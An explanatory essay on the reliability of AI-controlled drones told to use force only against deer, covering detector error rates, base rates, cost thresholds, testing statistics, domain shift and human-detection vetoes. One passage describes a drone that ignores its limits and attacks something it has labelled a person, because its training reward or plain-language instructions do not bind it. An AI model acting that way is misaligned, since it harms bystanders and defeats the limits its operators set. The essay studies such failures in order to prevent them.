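# Can an AI-controlled drone be trusted to use force only against one kind of target? The case of deer

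## What it takes to limit a drone's force to one kind of target

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Armed forces already use such weapons, typically against missiles, radars and warships and mostly where no civilians are present, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A drone that chases or shoots deer by itself works in the same way, although its target is an animal and its user may be a farmer. It is also about the simplest case, because a deer doesn't become a different kind of target, disguise itself or surrender.

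Suppose a farmer sends up an AI-controlled drone with orders to act only against deer in one field. Deer are the target class, the kind of thing the drone may use force against. The field also holds cattle, two dogs, some stones still warm from the sun and a family walking along the hedge, all of which are non-targets. Carrying out the order takes at least eight steps. Someone has to define the target class, and the drone then has to sense the field, detect objects in it, classify them, select one, aim, act and stop.

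### From the order to the effect

Other writers divide the chain into different steps. *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, uses three: sensor, analysis, force. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses a six-step military version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The longer chain suits the deer field because each step can fail in a different way.

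A drone can't act on the word "deer" until someone turns it into a pattern of sensor data, which Article 36 calls a target profile. The profile of an anti-personnel mine can be as crude as a weight of more than 10 kg on a spring; for an anti-vehicle mine the figure is more like 150 kg. The designers used weight to stand for people and vehicles, but a large dog also fits the first profile and a cow fits both. A narrower profile would exclude the cow, but narrow profiles also miss real targets whose sensor data are slightly off. In a podcast on the same subject, Article 36 adds that a machine does not recognise a person as a person. Words like "recognise" and "mistake" are convenient shorthand for whether the drone's data match a pattern.

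Since nobody picks out the individual deer, what the drone strikes depends heavily on how its target is defined. For war, the ICRC concludes that whoever activates such a weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. In much the same way, a farmer who launches the drone has to judge beforehand the risk that it will strike the dogs.

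The drone then has to sense the field, perhaps with a thermal camera, which records the heat that objects give off. Chretien, Theau and Menard tested automatic detection from a drone over captive deer, elk, bison and wolves. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) reports that they found thermal images largely more accurate than ordinary colour images, but that warm rocks looked like animals and ground heated during the day hid real ones. Warm ground can also hide people. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018), which describes drone flights in search of people, notes that the ground can be nearly as warm as a person around solar noon and for several hours afterwards. Flying at 70 metres instead of 100 made no meaningful difference to how many people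 the system found. If the drone misses a deer, the farmer loses some beans, but missing a person is far more serious because the drone then has no reason to withhold force.

Detecting means marking that something is there, and classifying means giving it a name. Modern programs usually do both at once. Selecting comes next, and means choosing between alternatives by some criterion. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) argues that people do much of the selecting before launch, when they fix the category of target, and that the weapon only finds members of that category. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches an area for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a match. A deer drone would do this with animal shapes. If there are six deer in the field and one stands directly in front of the family at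 the hedge, a drone that simply takes the best match could attack that deer, because its criterion doesn't take the family into account.

Both the deer and the drone can move after the drone captures an image and before its force takes effect, so the aim can be off even when every earlier step was right. The force must then hit the deer and affect nothing else. Finally, the drone must stop when the deer leave, a child runs onto the field, or the farmer calls it back, which the farmer can't do if the radio link has failed. The ICRC wants rules requiring human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, and some defensive weapons on ships and vehicles already let an operator cancel an attack.

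The chain is delicate because no person stands in the middle of it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) compares autonomous weapons with software that only advises a human commander. Both can misidentify a target, but the commander may catch the software's error, while an autonomous weapon's error can lead immediately to a lethal strike.

### How a detector learns what a deer looks like

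A detector is a program that marks objects in an image and gives each one a label and a score. It learns to recognise deer from examples rather than from a written description. People collect many images, draw a box around every deer and label it "deer". The program produces its own boxes, which are mostly wrong at first. A training procedure compares them with the hand-drawn ones and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, of which there may be millions, to give a better answer. After many rounds, the developers test the detector on images they had kept aside. By then it has learned whatever separated deer from background in the training images, which may be the animal's outline but may also, in part, be the sort of meadow that deer stand in.

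The number attached to each box is the confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of a deer only if someone has gathered many boxes with this score and found a deer in about 80 out of every 100. The farmer or the manufacturer sets a threshold, and the machine treats everything that scores above it as a target.

The drone can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a non-target that it takes for a target, such as a calf that scores above the threshold, and a false negative is a deer that scores below it. Suppose 50 deer pass under the drone in a week, and it identifies 45 objects as deer, of which 40 are deer and five are calves. Its recall, the share of real deer that it recognised, is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. Its precision, the share of objects identified as deer that really were deer, is 40 out of 45, or 89 per cent. If the farmer raises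 the threshold, the drone might identify only 31 objects as deer and be right about 30. Precision would rise to 97 per cent and recall would fall to 60 per cent. The drone would mistake four fewer calves for deer, but it would miss ten more deer, which could then eat the beans.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. In *Geofenced Unmanned Aerial Robotic Defender for Deer Detection and Deterrence (GUARD)*, Temesgen, Jerez and colleagues (2025) put the best threshold for their deer-chasing drone at about 0.34, using a measure that gives precision and recall equal weight. Equal weight would be a strange choice for a drone that shoots, because it treats shooting the wrong animal as no worse than letting a deer get away.

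A detector trained only on deer has no label for a person. It either labels something as a deer or gives it no label, so an empty patch of grass and a child sitting in it can produce the same output.

### Mistaken identity, stray force and ignored limits

A drone meant for deer can harm something else in three ways. It can mistake a non-target for a deer (mistaken identity). It can identify a deer correctly but use force that also reaches something else (stray force). Or it can recognise a non-target and act against it anyway (ignored limit).

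Hunting accidents include cases of both mistaken identity and stray force. The Iowa Department of Natural Resources' *2025 Hunting Incident Recap* describes a case of mistaken identity from 6 December 2025. A deer hunter walking into a snowy field at dawn heard a noise, took it for a deer and fired into the trees from about 30 feet. The animal ran into a bean field, where it was shot again. The hunters realised it was a cow only after it was down. The remedies for this kind of mistake are to look more carefully, require more certainty before firing, or hold fire when the evidence is poor.

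None of this keeps a shot at the right target from hitting something else. In a case on file with IHEA-USA, an association for hunter education, a hunter fired at a deer about 130 yards away. The bullet passed through the deer, crossed a road, broke the window of a house and hit a person inside in the foot, some 80 yards behind the animal. In January 2025 a man in Iowa shot at a deer and hit his neighbours' house, the Iowa DNR concluded from the bullet and its direction. Michigan DNR (2025) lists an incident in which a shot at a deer probably ricocheted and hit another member of the hunting party in the face as he sat in a blind roughly 370 yards from the shooter. A shot can also hit a second animal of the right species. Anchorage Daily News (2015) reported on a hunter in Alaska whose bullet went through one caribou and killed another, which put him over his limit.

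In all four cases, the hunter correctly identified the animal he was shooting at. A test of identification alone would count them all as successes, and a machine using a detector with perfect precision and recall could have caused the same injuries. To prevent them, the machine would also need to know what is beside and behind the target and how far its force will carry.

A drone may also ignore its limit, flying at a person even though its own software has labelled them "person" with a high score. In a simple program, this would be a bug, a missing line that should have stopped the drone. The failure is harder to rule out when the drone learns its behaviour through training. The drone of Temesgen and colleagues, for example, learns in simulation from a reward for covering the field, deterring deer and conserving battery, and the description of that reward has no entry for leaving other creatures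 alone. The failure is harder still to rule out when an AI model receives its limits in plain language, because nothing in the wording forces the model's output to comply. Better cameras would not fix this failure. The relevant evidence comes from putting non-targets in front of the complete drone, checking that it has labelled them correctly, and watching what it does next.

### Which classes can a camera settle?

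Deer are a relatively easy target class because whether an animal is a deer depends on its body, which a camera can record. Even if the view is poor, the animal either is or isn't a deer, and that doesn't change between launch and the moment the force takes effect.

Limiting a drone to stags is harder than limiting it to deer. Sex is a physical trait, just as species is, but the sign of it visible from a distance is the antlers, which males of most deer species shed every year. For some months afterwards, a stag looks much like a large hind.

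A tank has a distinctive shape, and the ICRC counts tanks among the objects that are military by nature, so their status varies less with circumstances than that of most other things. But two armies may drive the same model, and then its shape does not show whose tank it is. Appearance is less useful for trucks, even in a sharp image. A truck that soldiers have taken over is a military objective only while they use it for military purposes, and the ICRC warns that a weapon set to strike such trucks could also be triggered by similar ones full of fleeing civilians.

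Enemy soldiers are harder still to identify. Uniforms help, but the law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and that can also depend on what people are doing and why. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he plans to sell them for his own profit, he remains protected from attack, but if he is stealing them to help the enemy, he may be attacked while he does so. No sensor measures this difference in motive. Lundgren and Wood judge that machine methods are generally more reliable at identifying vehicles and other platforms than at assessing whether a person is a combatant.

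A drone must recognise soldiers who have surrendered in order to spare them, but they look the same as they did seconds earlier, when they were targets. States have not agreed on a single gesture of surrender. Some take a white flag to mean surrender, while others take it as a wish to talk. The ICRC notes that a man raising his arms to surrender may produce much the same sensor data as one about to shoulder a weapon. A wounded man may be unconscious and make no gesture at all. Whether a soldier should be spared depends on his conduct, intention and physical condition, which his appearance can at best suggest.

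This ranking limits what can be inferred from deer. If machines can't reliably tell deer from calves, that is a bad sign for every class further down. If they do it very well, that is fair evidence that they could recognize tanks in open country, but very little evidence that they could judge whether a man with his hands half raised is surrendering.

### Chasing and killing

Suppose the drone mistakes one of the farmer's dogs for a deer and goes after it. If the drone only chases, the dog runs to the house and is back in the field the next morning, but if the drone shoots, the dog dies. The detector, threshold and error may be identical in both cases, but no one can undo the shooting.

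A chase lasts long enough for the camera to take a second and third look, for the label to change from "deer" to "dog", and for the farmer to call the drone off. A bullet can't be stopped once it is fired, so every check has to come before the shot. Chasing also lets developers learn from mistakes with tolerable harm. A developer can let a drone that only chases make fifty errors over a season and count them, which would be wrong to do with a drone that kills.

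Still, "only chasing" describes the designer's intent. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon's lethality depends as much on how people use it as on its design, and they prefer the term "less lethal" because non-lethality generally cannot be guaranteed. A frightened deer may run onto a road, and a horse may bolt from a low-flying drone with a rider on its back. Such harm is also stray force, and it can be fatal. Chasing has the large advantage of making most errors reversible, but a drone that only chases still needs to hold back when people or livestock are in the way.

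## How error rates and rarity decide what a drone hits

Precision, the share of a drone's chosen targets that really are deer, depends on both the drone's detector and how common deer are among the things the drone flies over. The same detector can have a precision of about 90% over one piece of land and about 10% over another.

### Ten deer in a field, ten deer on a hillside

Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of the deer it scans (its recall) and 1 per cent of everything else (its false-positive rate). In a small field it scans 100 objects, ten of them deer. On average it flags nine of the deer and 0.9 of the other 90 objects, so about 91 per cent of its targets are deer. Over a week on a hillside it scans 10,010 objects, of which ten are deer and the rest are sheep, stones, tree stumps and the occasional walker. On average it again flags nine deer, but it also flags 100 of the other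 10,000 objects, so only nine of its 109 targets, or about 8 per cent, are deer.

The same counting gives a general formula. The base rate is the share of all objects encountered that are deer, and

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

Odds make the effect of rarity easier to see. Recall divided by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a flag points to a deer. For this detector, it is 90. Multiplying the odds of a deer before the drone looked by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. In the small field, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:1. On the hillside, it raises them from 1:1,000 to only 9:100.

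*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this arithmetic to the tools that American courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence before trial. If 3 per cent of defendants do, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for its "high risk" label to be right half the time. Pollanen puts existing tools at roughly 2 to 6. The same limit applies to neural networks and human judgement. A deer detector with a ratio of 90 is far better than the court tools, but it would need a ratio of 1,000 for its detections on the hillside to be right half the time.

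People often overlook the base rate. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) discusses a well-known question about a medical test that catches every case of a disease but also comes out positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, only about 2 per cent of positive results are correct. This is easier to see by counting people than by multiplying percentages. Among 1,000 people, the one sick person tests positive, and so do about fifty healthy ones.

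Test reports can hide the problem, because developers tend to test on images with plenty of deer. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision can mislead when the test data contain too many examples of the rare class, and recommends discussing false positives in relation to how common the other class is. The farmer would therefore need to ask how many sheep and stones the drone will pass in a week.

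A drone that works well also lowers its own precision, because it makes deer rarer. If it drives nine of the ten deer off the hillside, fewer than 1 per cent of its later targets will be deer. The number of wrong targets stays at about 100 a week, and the harm to the sheep depends on that number.

### When a shot is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that an object is a deer. Shooting a deer gains the farmer B, shooting anything else loses L, and holding fire gains and loses nothing. The expected result of a shot is then pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when

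p > L ÷ (L + B).

If the gain and the loss are equal, the drone should act whenever the object is more likely than not to be a deer. If it only chases, and frightening a dog is ten times as bad as driving off a deer is good, the threshold is 0.91. If it shoots, and a wrong shot is 10,000 times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 10,000 ÷ 10,001, or 0.9999. An object with a 0.999 probability of being a deer falls short of this, and shooting at it would lose the farmer about nine times B on average.

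The general rule, from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), is to choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, even if another answer is more probable. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. A drone follows the same rule when it holds fire on a probable deer.

In practice L depends on what the drone shoots by mistake. Shooting a stone wastes a bullet, shooting a calf loses the farmer a calf, and shooting a child is a catastrophe. Elkan's rule therefore weights the loss from shooting each thing the object might be by its probability, then adds up the results. If two objects each have a 99.9 per cent chance of being a deer, it can still be right to shoot one and not the other, depending on what else each might be. A detector trained only on deer can't estimate the probabilities of those alternatives. Someone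 who thinks no number of saved beans justifies a risk to a child would set the threshold still closer to 1.

The cost rule is very hard to meet when deer are rare. If the hillside has one deer for every 1,000 other objects, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of ten million to raise the odds that the flagged object is a deer to 10,000 to 1. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the deer must therefore wrongly flag no more than about one in 11 million other objects.

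Developers usually choose thresholds in other ways. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, treats both kinds of error as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. On the hillside, a broken detector that never flags anything is more accurate (99.9 per cent) than the working one (99.0 per cent).

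Another common measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of correctly flagged deer, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false positives and the missed deer. In the earlier example with 50 deer, the lower threshold (40 deer and five calves flagged) has the better F1, at 0.84 compared with 0.74 for the higher one (30 deer and one calf). But if shooting a calf is 10,000 times as bad as shooting a deer is good, the lower threshold does about five times as much net harm as the higher one, and the farmer would do best not to use the drone at all.

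Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if a program's scores are true probabilities, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half that F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 0.5. The 0.34 threshold that Temesgen and colleagues gave for their deer-chasing drone is within this limit. A shooting drone with such a threshold would fire at some objects that probably aren't deer. Lipton and colleagues also showed that a program that can't tell targets from other objects gets its best F1 by labelling everything as a target.

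### Why a score of 0.99 may mean 9 per cent

The cost rule needs a probability, but a detector supplies a confidence score. Scores are called calibrated when they match the observed share of right answers. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) cites earlier findings that the confidence of modern neural networks often fails to match their accuracy, and notes that evaluations commonly use a fixed threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5.

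Developers can correct the scores after training. They collect a set of detections, check which ones were right, and fit a curve that converts each score into the share of detections with that score that were right. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that this brought scores significantly closer to the real chance of being right.

However, recalibration doesn't help the detector tell deer from stones. Pollanen proves that any conversion that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold unchanged. A warm stone that scored higher than a deer before the correction will still score higher afterwards. Checking the highest scores also takes a lot of data. A score of 0.9999 should mean one error in 10,000 detections, so a developer would need tens of thousands of checked detections with scores that high to find out whether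 it does.

A detector's calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose the developers calibrated their detector on images in which half the objects were deer, and it gives an object a score of 0.99. Elkan derived how to adjust such a probability when only the base rate changes. The score corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. On the hillside deer are outnumbered 1,000 to 1, so the odds fall to 99 to 1,000, and the object has about a 9 per cent chance of being a deer. The score was correct for the calibration images, but it greatly overstates the chance that the object on the hillside is a deer.

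### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the developers disable the weapon and fly the drone past n non-targets, and it flags none of them. If its true error rate is e, the chance of this result is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for e gives approximately 3/n, provided n is more than about 30. Any higher error rate would produce at least one error in more than 95 per cent of such tests. This 3/n limit is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report operations without complications, as the highest complication risk compatible with their results.

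So 300 clean encounters show only that the error rate is probably below 1 per cent, and a drone with an error rate just under 1 per cent would still pick about 100 wrong targets a week on the hillside. The same calculation applies to the clean trial of the Felixer, an Australian machine that sprays poison on feral cats. A drone needs about three million clean encounters to show that its error rate is probably below one in a million. At 10,000 encounters a week, this takes 300 weeks, or nearly six years. A single error in that time raises the number of encounters needed to about 4.7 million.

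Even with a limit of one error per million objects, a thousand drones on a thousand such hillsides would together choose about ten wrong targets every week. Other industries set stricter limits, although they count failures per hour instead of per object. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) gives a limit for road vehicles of one failure in 100 million driving hours.

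The mix of encounters also matters more than the total. If only 300 of the three million clean encounters were with people, the upper bound on the error rate for people is 1 per cent, however many stones the drone correctly ignored. The count also assumes that the error rate stays constant. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which reviews methods for estimating the failure rates of self-driving cars, notes that this assumption may not hold when developers update the software or the surroundings change. If the drone's detector is updated each spring, the count might have to restart every year and never reach the full six years.

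### A hundred frames of the same stone

Video seems to offer a shortcut, because a camera that takes 30 frames a second produces three million in 28 hours. It also seems to make each decision much safer. If the detector mistakes a stone for a deer in 1 per cent of frames, and errors in different frames are independent, then a drone that acts only after three deer detections in a row would have a one in a million chance of error on any three frames of a stone.

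Both calculations assume that the frames are independent. But they all show the same stone, with the same shape and warmth, seen by the same camera against the same grass. If the stone resembles a deer in one frame, it probably does in the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) makes this point about missed vehicles, arguing that a detector's successes and failures tend to persist because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its environment.

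Some errors come and go from frame to frame. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Thiruvathukal, 2022) describes how sensor noise or small changes in light can make detectors give different answers for images that look alike to people. Across several sets of video, modern detectors were 83.2 to 97.1 per cent consistent from frame to frame. Combining frames can remove much of this inconsistency. For example, the method in *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) discards anything it tracks for fewer than five frames in a row as a probable false positive.

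Suppose four-fifths of the detector's wrong flags are flicker, and the rest come from stones that look like deer from the air for as long as the drone watches. Voting over many frames could then reduce the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but that is still 2,000 times the one in a million that the multiplication gave. Flying round to the other side of the stone, or coming back when it has cooled, would give the drone more information than another hundred frames from the same place.

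A study of self-driving cars shows how much this matters for testing. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined programs that detect cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They ran 240 tests of whether a threshold kept the share of wrong detections below a given limit. The tests gave a definite yes or no in 168 cases when they counted each frame as independent, but in only five when they counted each continuous recording as one unit, as the dependence between frames requires. Confirming a limit of 1 per cent takes about 300 independent recordings, even if none contains an error. One of their two collections had 6,019 frames for this purpose, but from just 150 recordings.

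### When the land differs from the test

Even three million independent encounters are evidence only about encounters of the same kind. Domain shift is a difference between the conditions a detector was trained on and those it is used in. For the deer drone, it could be snow, a new camera, or a neighbour's herd of small brown cattle. A change in the base rate is a mild case, because a developer who knows the new rate can calculate a correction, but no such formula is available if the stones start to look different on camera.

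The rule of three assumes a random sample, but developers take test images from search engines, or from places and days that suit them. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that an error bound from such a collection doesn't hold for the images a system will meet in use, and that making the collection larger doesn't fix this. But they accept that every X-ray taken at one hospital over a year could serve as a random sample for that hospital, if its X-rays don't change much from year to year. Similarly, a drone that spent a year over one farm with its weapon disabled would produce fair evidence about that farm, but not about a neighboring one.

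Shift can also be hard to notice. In one comparison, Patel and Jung used recordings made in clear weather to set a threshold for accepting detections. In those recordings, on average 9 per cent of the accepted detections in a frame were wrong. With the same threshold in rain, the figure was 17 per cent. Yet a standard measure of how well the program's uncertainty separated right detections from wrong ones was no worse in rain, so someone who checked only that measure would have missed the increase in errors. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the whole cause.

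Calibration often fails in new conditions as well. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a detector may then give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to right ones, and this is difficult to correct without labelled examples from those conditions. Correcting the scores may also not be enough. In an experiment with foggy street scenes described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), recalibration improved the scores, but the detector still placed its boxes less accurately than in clear weather. This is a serious fault for a drone that aims at the box. In war, the new conditions can be as simple as a change in military uniforms, an example mentioned by Colijn and Podar (2025) in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a short paper critical of such weapons.

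### Declining to act

One remedy is abstention, where the drone does not classify an object, and so does not act, when the evidence is weak. A farmer can usually accept this, since waiting means losing only some beans.

For a drone that can only shoot or not shoot, abstention amounts to a higher threshold, because "not a deer" and "not sure" both lead it to hold fire. A strict enough threshold meets any error limit because the drone almost never shoots, but it can also miss many deer. Among the thresholds that Patel and Jung carried over to new conditions, those that met the 1 per cent limit kept at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. At that rate, the drone on the hillside would shoot fewer than three of the nine deer it had flagged.

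The losses can also fall unevenly. In *Oh Deer, How Should I Handle This?* (Markoff, Praschl and colleagues, 2026), a program sorted adult male red deer from females and young. Letting it abstain raised its accuracy from 95.4 to 98.9 per cent, but it declined to classify 45.9 per cent of the males.

Abstention is more useful when the drone responds to uncertainty by gathering more information, such as by looking from another angle or asking the farmer. This takes time and attention, but it can help the drone identify some of the deer that a higher threshold would exclude.

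Abstention can't catch a confident mistake, because the drone's measure of uncertainty is its own score or something else computed from the same image. If a calf in unfamiliar light scores 0.99999 as a deer, that score won't make the drone abstain. Abstention therefore works best on errors the detector makes with low confidence, but domain shift can produce confident ones.

### A separate check for people

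The developers can also add a second detector only for people and block the shot whenever it detects someone nearby. Unlike abstention, this veto also protects people near the target from stray shots.

Under the cost rule, if hitting a person is at least 10,000 times as bad as shooting a deer is good, the drone should hold fire whenever the chance of a person in the danger area exceeds about one in 10,000. The veto should therefore block a shot on even very weak evidence that a person is there, and most of its alarms will be false. Suppose a person is in danger in one of every 1,000 possible shots, and the veto catches 99 per cent of such cases but also blocks 5 per cent of safe shots. About 2 per cent of its alarms will be right, as with the medical test. This is acceptable for a veto, because each false alarm loses one chance at a deer, while the risk to people falls a hundredfold.

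The hundredfold reduction depends on the veto catching 99 per cent of people in the field, which is hard to establish. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that an object the detector misses, such as a person, has no confidence score, so there is nothing to recalibrate. According to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), an ordinary detector also doesn't estimate the chance that a piece of ground is empty. A result of "no person found" therefore doesn't meet the cost rule's requirement of 99.99 per cent certainty that nobody is there.

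Domain shift adds to the risk because it can make a detector's errors more likely to be the dangerous kind. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports on a detector that its developers trained on one collection of street images and tested on another. At the chosen threshold, most of its errors were missed objects, which would allow a shot to go ahead if a drone relied on the detector to veto it.

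The two detectors may also fail together. If both use the same thermal camera, ground as warm as a human body can hide a walker from the veto while the main detector classifies a warm stone as a deer. A different kind of sensor would make shared failures less likely, but it would add weight and false alarms, and thick leaves can block several kinds of sensor at once. The veto also protects only people within view. The dogs and calves would need their own vetoes, and someone behind the hedge could be outside the picture but within range of the bullet.

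## Tests on aerial images of deer

The error rates of the detector on the hillside were hypothetical. Real ones come mostly from wildlife surveys, in which biologists fly a drone over an area to estimate how many deer live there. These drones carry only cameras, and a wrong label only makes the estimate slightly wrong.

### A deer in a few dozen pixels

A picture taken from straight above shows mostly a deer's back and little of its legs or face. If the drone flies high enough not to frighten the deer, the animal also covers very few pixels. Markoff and colleagues, whose program sorted stags from other red deer, used pictures taken from 30 to 60 metres up. The image they cut out around each animal was typically 72 by 67 pixels, and the deer spanned only a few tens of pixels. *No Effect of a Commercially Used Odor Repellent for Roe Deer* (2025), which used drones to look for fawns in meadows,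 calculates that a fawn seen from 40 metres covers about 3.5 by 3.5 pixels of a thermal image. That is just above the usual minimum for detecting small objects, but a dozen pixels can show little more than that something warm is there.

Deer also spend much of their time in conditions where cameras work badly. Temesgen and colleagues note that deer tend to be active at sunrise and after sunset, when a colour camera has little light. By day they often stand in shade or under trees. Krishnan, Jones and colleagues (2023) photographed captive deer in Mississippi in daylight for *Fusion of visible and thermal images improves automated detection and classification*, and about 60 per cent of the deer were in shadow. A thermal camera needs no light, but it loses the colour of the coat and most fine detail, so a deer appears as a bright blob among other warm things.

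### Warm rocks, cows and hay bales

*Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* describes flights in search of people, in which precision depended heavily on the other warm things in the area. One evening, the program marked 11 objects in an area with 15 people, and ten of the objects were people. The next evening, it marked 289 objects in an area with 25 people, and only seven of the objects were people. Precision fell from 91 to 2 per cent, mainly because of hot rocks, which also hid some of the people near or on top of them.

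That was in 2017, with a program that relied heavily on temperature. Newer detectors also learn shapes, but warm objects still mislead both people and programs. *Estimating the density of raccoon dogs (Nyctereutes procyonoides) and water deer* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes surveys in South Korea in which pilots watched live thermal video. When a warm spot looked like an animal, the pilot interrupted the flight to fly over to it and identify it with a colour camera and zoom. Some of these spots turned out to be rubbish or another species. The second look worked well because the drone was in a better position, but it needed a person at the controls.

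Researchers may not know what they have filmed at night. For *An empirical study of automatic wildlife detection using drone thermal imaging*, Chang, Vuong and colleagues (2023) filmed Australian forest by drone after dark. Observers on the ground could check only 64 of the warm shapes in the images, so the researchers labelled all 1,814 "suspected wildlife signature". A detector trained on these images can learn to find what people suspect is an animal, but the images can't be used to test whether it can tell a wallaby from a dog.

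Krishnan and colleagues trained detectors on deer, cows and horses together, and show some of the mistakes. In one image, the detector labelled two of three deer as cows, and in another it labelled two hay bales as cows. These errors are harmless for a drone that acts only against deer, because it would take no action against anything labelled as a cow. The dangerous error is labelling a cow as a deer, because the drone could then use force against a farmer's cattle. The study doesn't report a separate count of that error, but with colour images alone, 28 per cent of the objects labelled as deer were something else.

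### The marsh deer that people missed

*Efficient Endangered Deer Species Monitoring with UAV Aerial Imagery and Deep Learning* (Roca, Giribet and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for marsh deer, an endangered species of the Paraná Delta in Argentina. Drones had taken 39,798 photographs there from a height of 45 metres, in winter, when the trees have fewer leaves. Four experts and 168 trained volunteers searched the photographs, with at least two people checking each one, and found 231 deer. They also found 88 images with cows, which people can mistake for deer because the two are similar in size and colour. The researchers trained the detector on 140 images with deer, 54 with cows, three with other animals and 575 with no animals, then tested it on 638 other images, of which 46 showed deer and 17 showed cows.

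The detector's mean average precision was 0.950. Researchers calculate this score by lowering the threshold step by step, which raises recall, and averaging the precision along the way. In this test, a detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the hand-drawn one by at least 10 per cent, a low requirement set because the deer are so small. A score near 1 means that the detector ranks deer above almost everything else in the test images. But the farmer needs to know what percentage of the objects above a particular threshold are deer, and the score doesn't measure that.

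The threshold and the share of images containing deer also make the result less reassuring for a drone that uses force. Roca and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.260 because it gave the best score, which is reasonable for a census, where an expert can check each detection and discard the cows. About one test image in 14 contained deer, compared with one in 170 in the whole survey. If a detector found every deer and raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of the images without deer, 89 per cent of its alarms would be correct on the test images, but only 37 per cent on the full survey.

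The researchers also tried the detector on Pampas deer, a paler species that lives in open grassland. It found some only after they lowered the threshold to about 0.1, and it missed others in the same picture. Roca and colleagues call this performance rather poor but also see an advantage in it, since a detector for marsh deer should not report Pampas deer. That advantage is fragile because the detector has no label for Pampas deer and scores them as weak examples of marsh deer. The new images were also taken from a different angle, so the change of species may not be the only reason for the low scores.

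People checking the photographs can miss deer, which is a problem for anyone who relies on such tests. During the work, the detector marked a deer that none of the observers had noticed. *Detection of Endangered Deer Species Using UAV Imagery* (Roca, Castro and colleagues, 2025) later compared newer detectors on the same photographs. They found more unlabelled deer, which experts confirmed, raising the count from 231 to 285. If people had overlooked all 54 extra deer, they had missed nearly one in five, despite checking every photograph at least twice.

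Image tests use human labels as the right answers, so deer that the labellers miss distort the results. If the detector finds one of these deer, the test records a false positive, and if the detector misses it too, the test records no error. The second case is the worrying one if the overlooked object is a person, because images that are difficult for people are likely to be difficult for the detector too.

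### Two cameras

Since colour and thermal cameras fail in different conditions, many researchers combine them. Krishnan and colleagues tried eight ways of merging the two images into one. On colour images alone, their better detector did well on horses (95 per cent precision and 93 per cent recall) and fairly well on cows (88 and 75 per cent), which stood out against the pasture. It did much worse on deer, with 72 per cent precision and 44 per cent recall. On thermal images alone, the figures for deer were 81 and 56 per cent.

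The merging method with the best overall score for deer raised recall to 86 per cent, but precision fell to 61 per cent. That is an improvement for a survey, but if a drone shot at these detections, about four in ten of its targets would not be deer. Another method had 100 per cent precision on deer but zero recall, so precision alone is not enough to judge a method. All these figures are very uncertain because the test images contained only 11 deer, and one deer more or less changes recall by nine percentage points.

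Dionne-Pierre, Foucher and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Fusion or Confusion?* with a newer detector and more images, but the images were of great blue herons and their nests. The detector missed 7 per cent of the birds and nests in colour images and 4 per cent in merged ones, while false positives rose from 8 to 9 per cent. A second approach ran a separate detector on each kind of image and kept every object that either one found. It missed the fewest birds and nests but had the most false positives. The cameras were hard to line up, so the results cover only the 39 per cent of image pairs with birds or nests that matched closely enough to use.

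Adding a second camera leads to fewer missed deer but more false alarms if the drone accepts a deer when either camera reports one, and the reverse if both must agree. A drone that uses force should require agreement before it treats something as a deer. In a separate check for people, it should hold fire when either camera suggests that someone is there.

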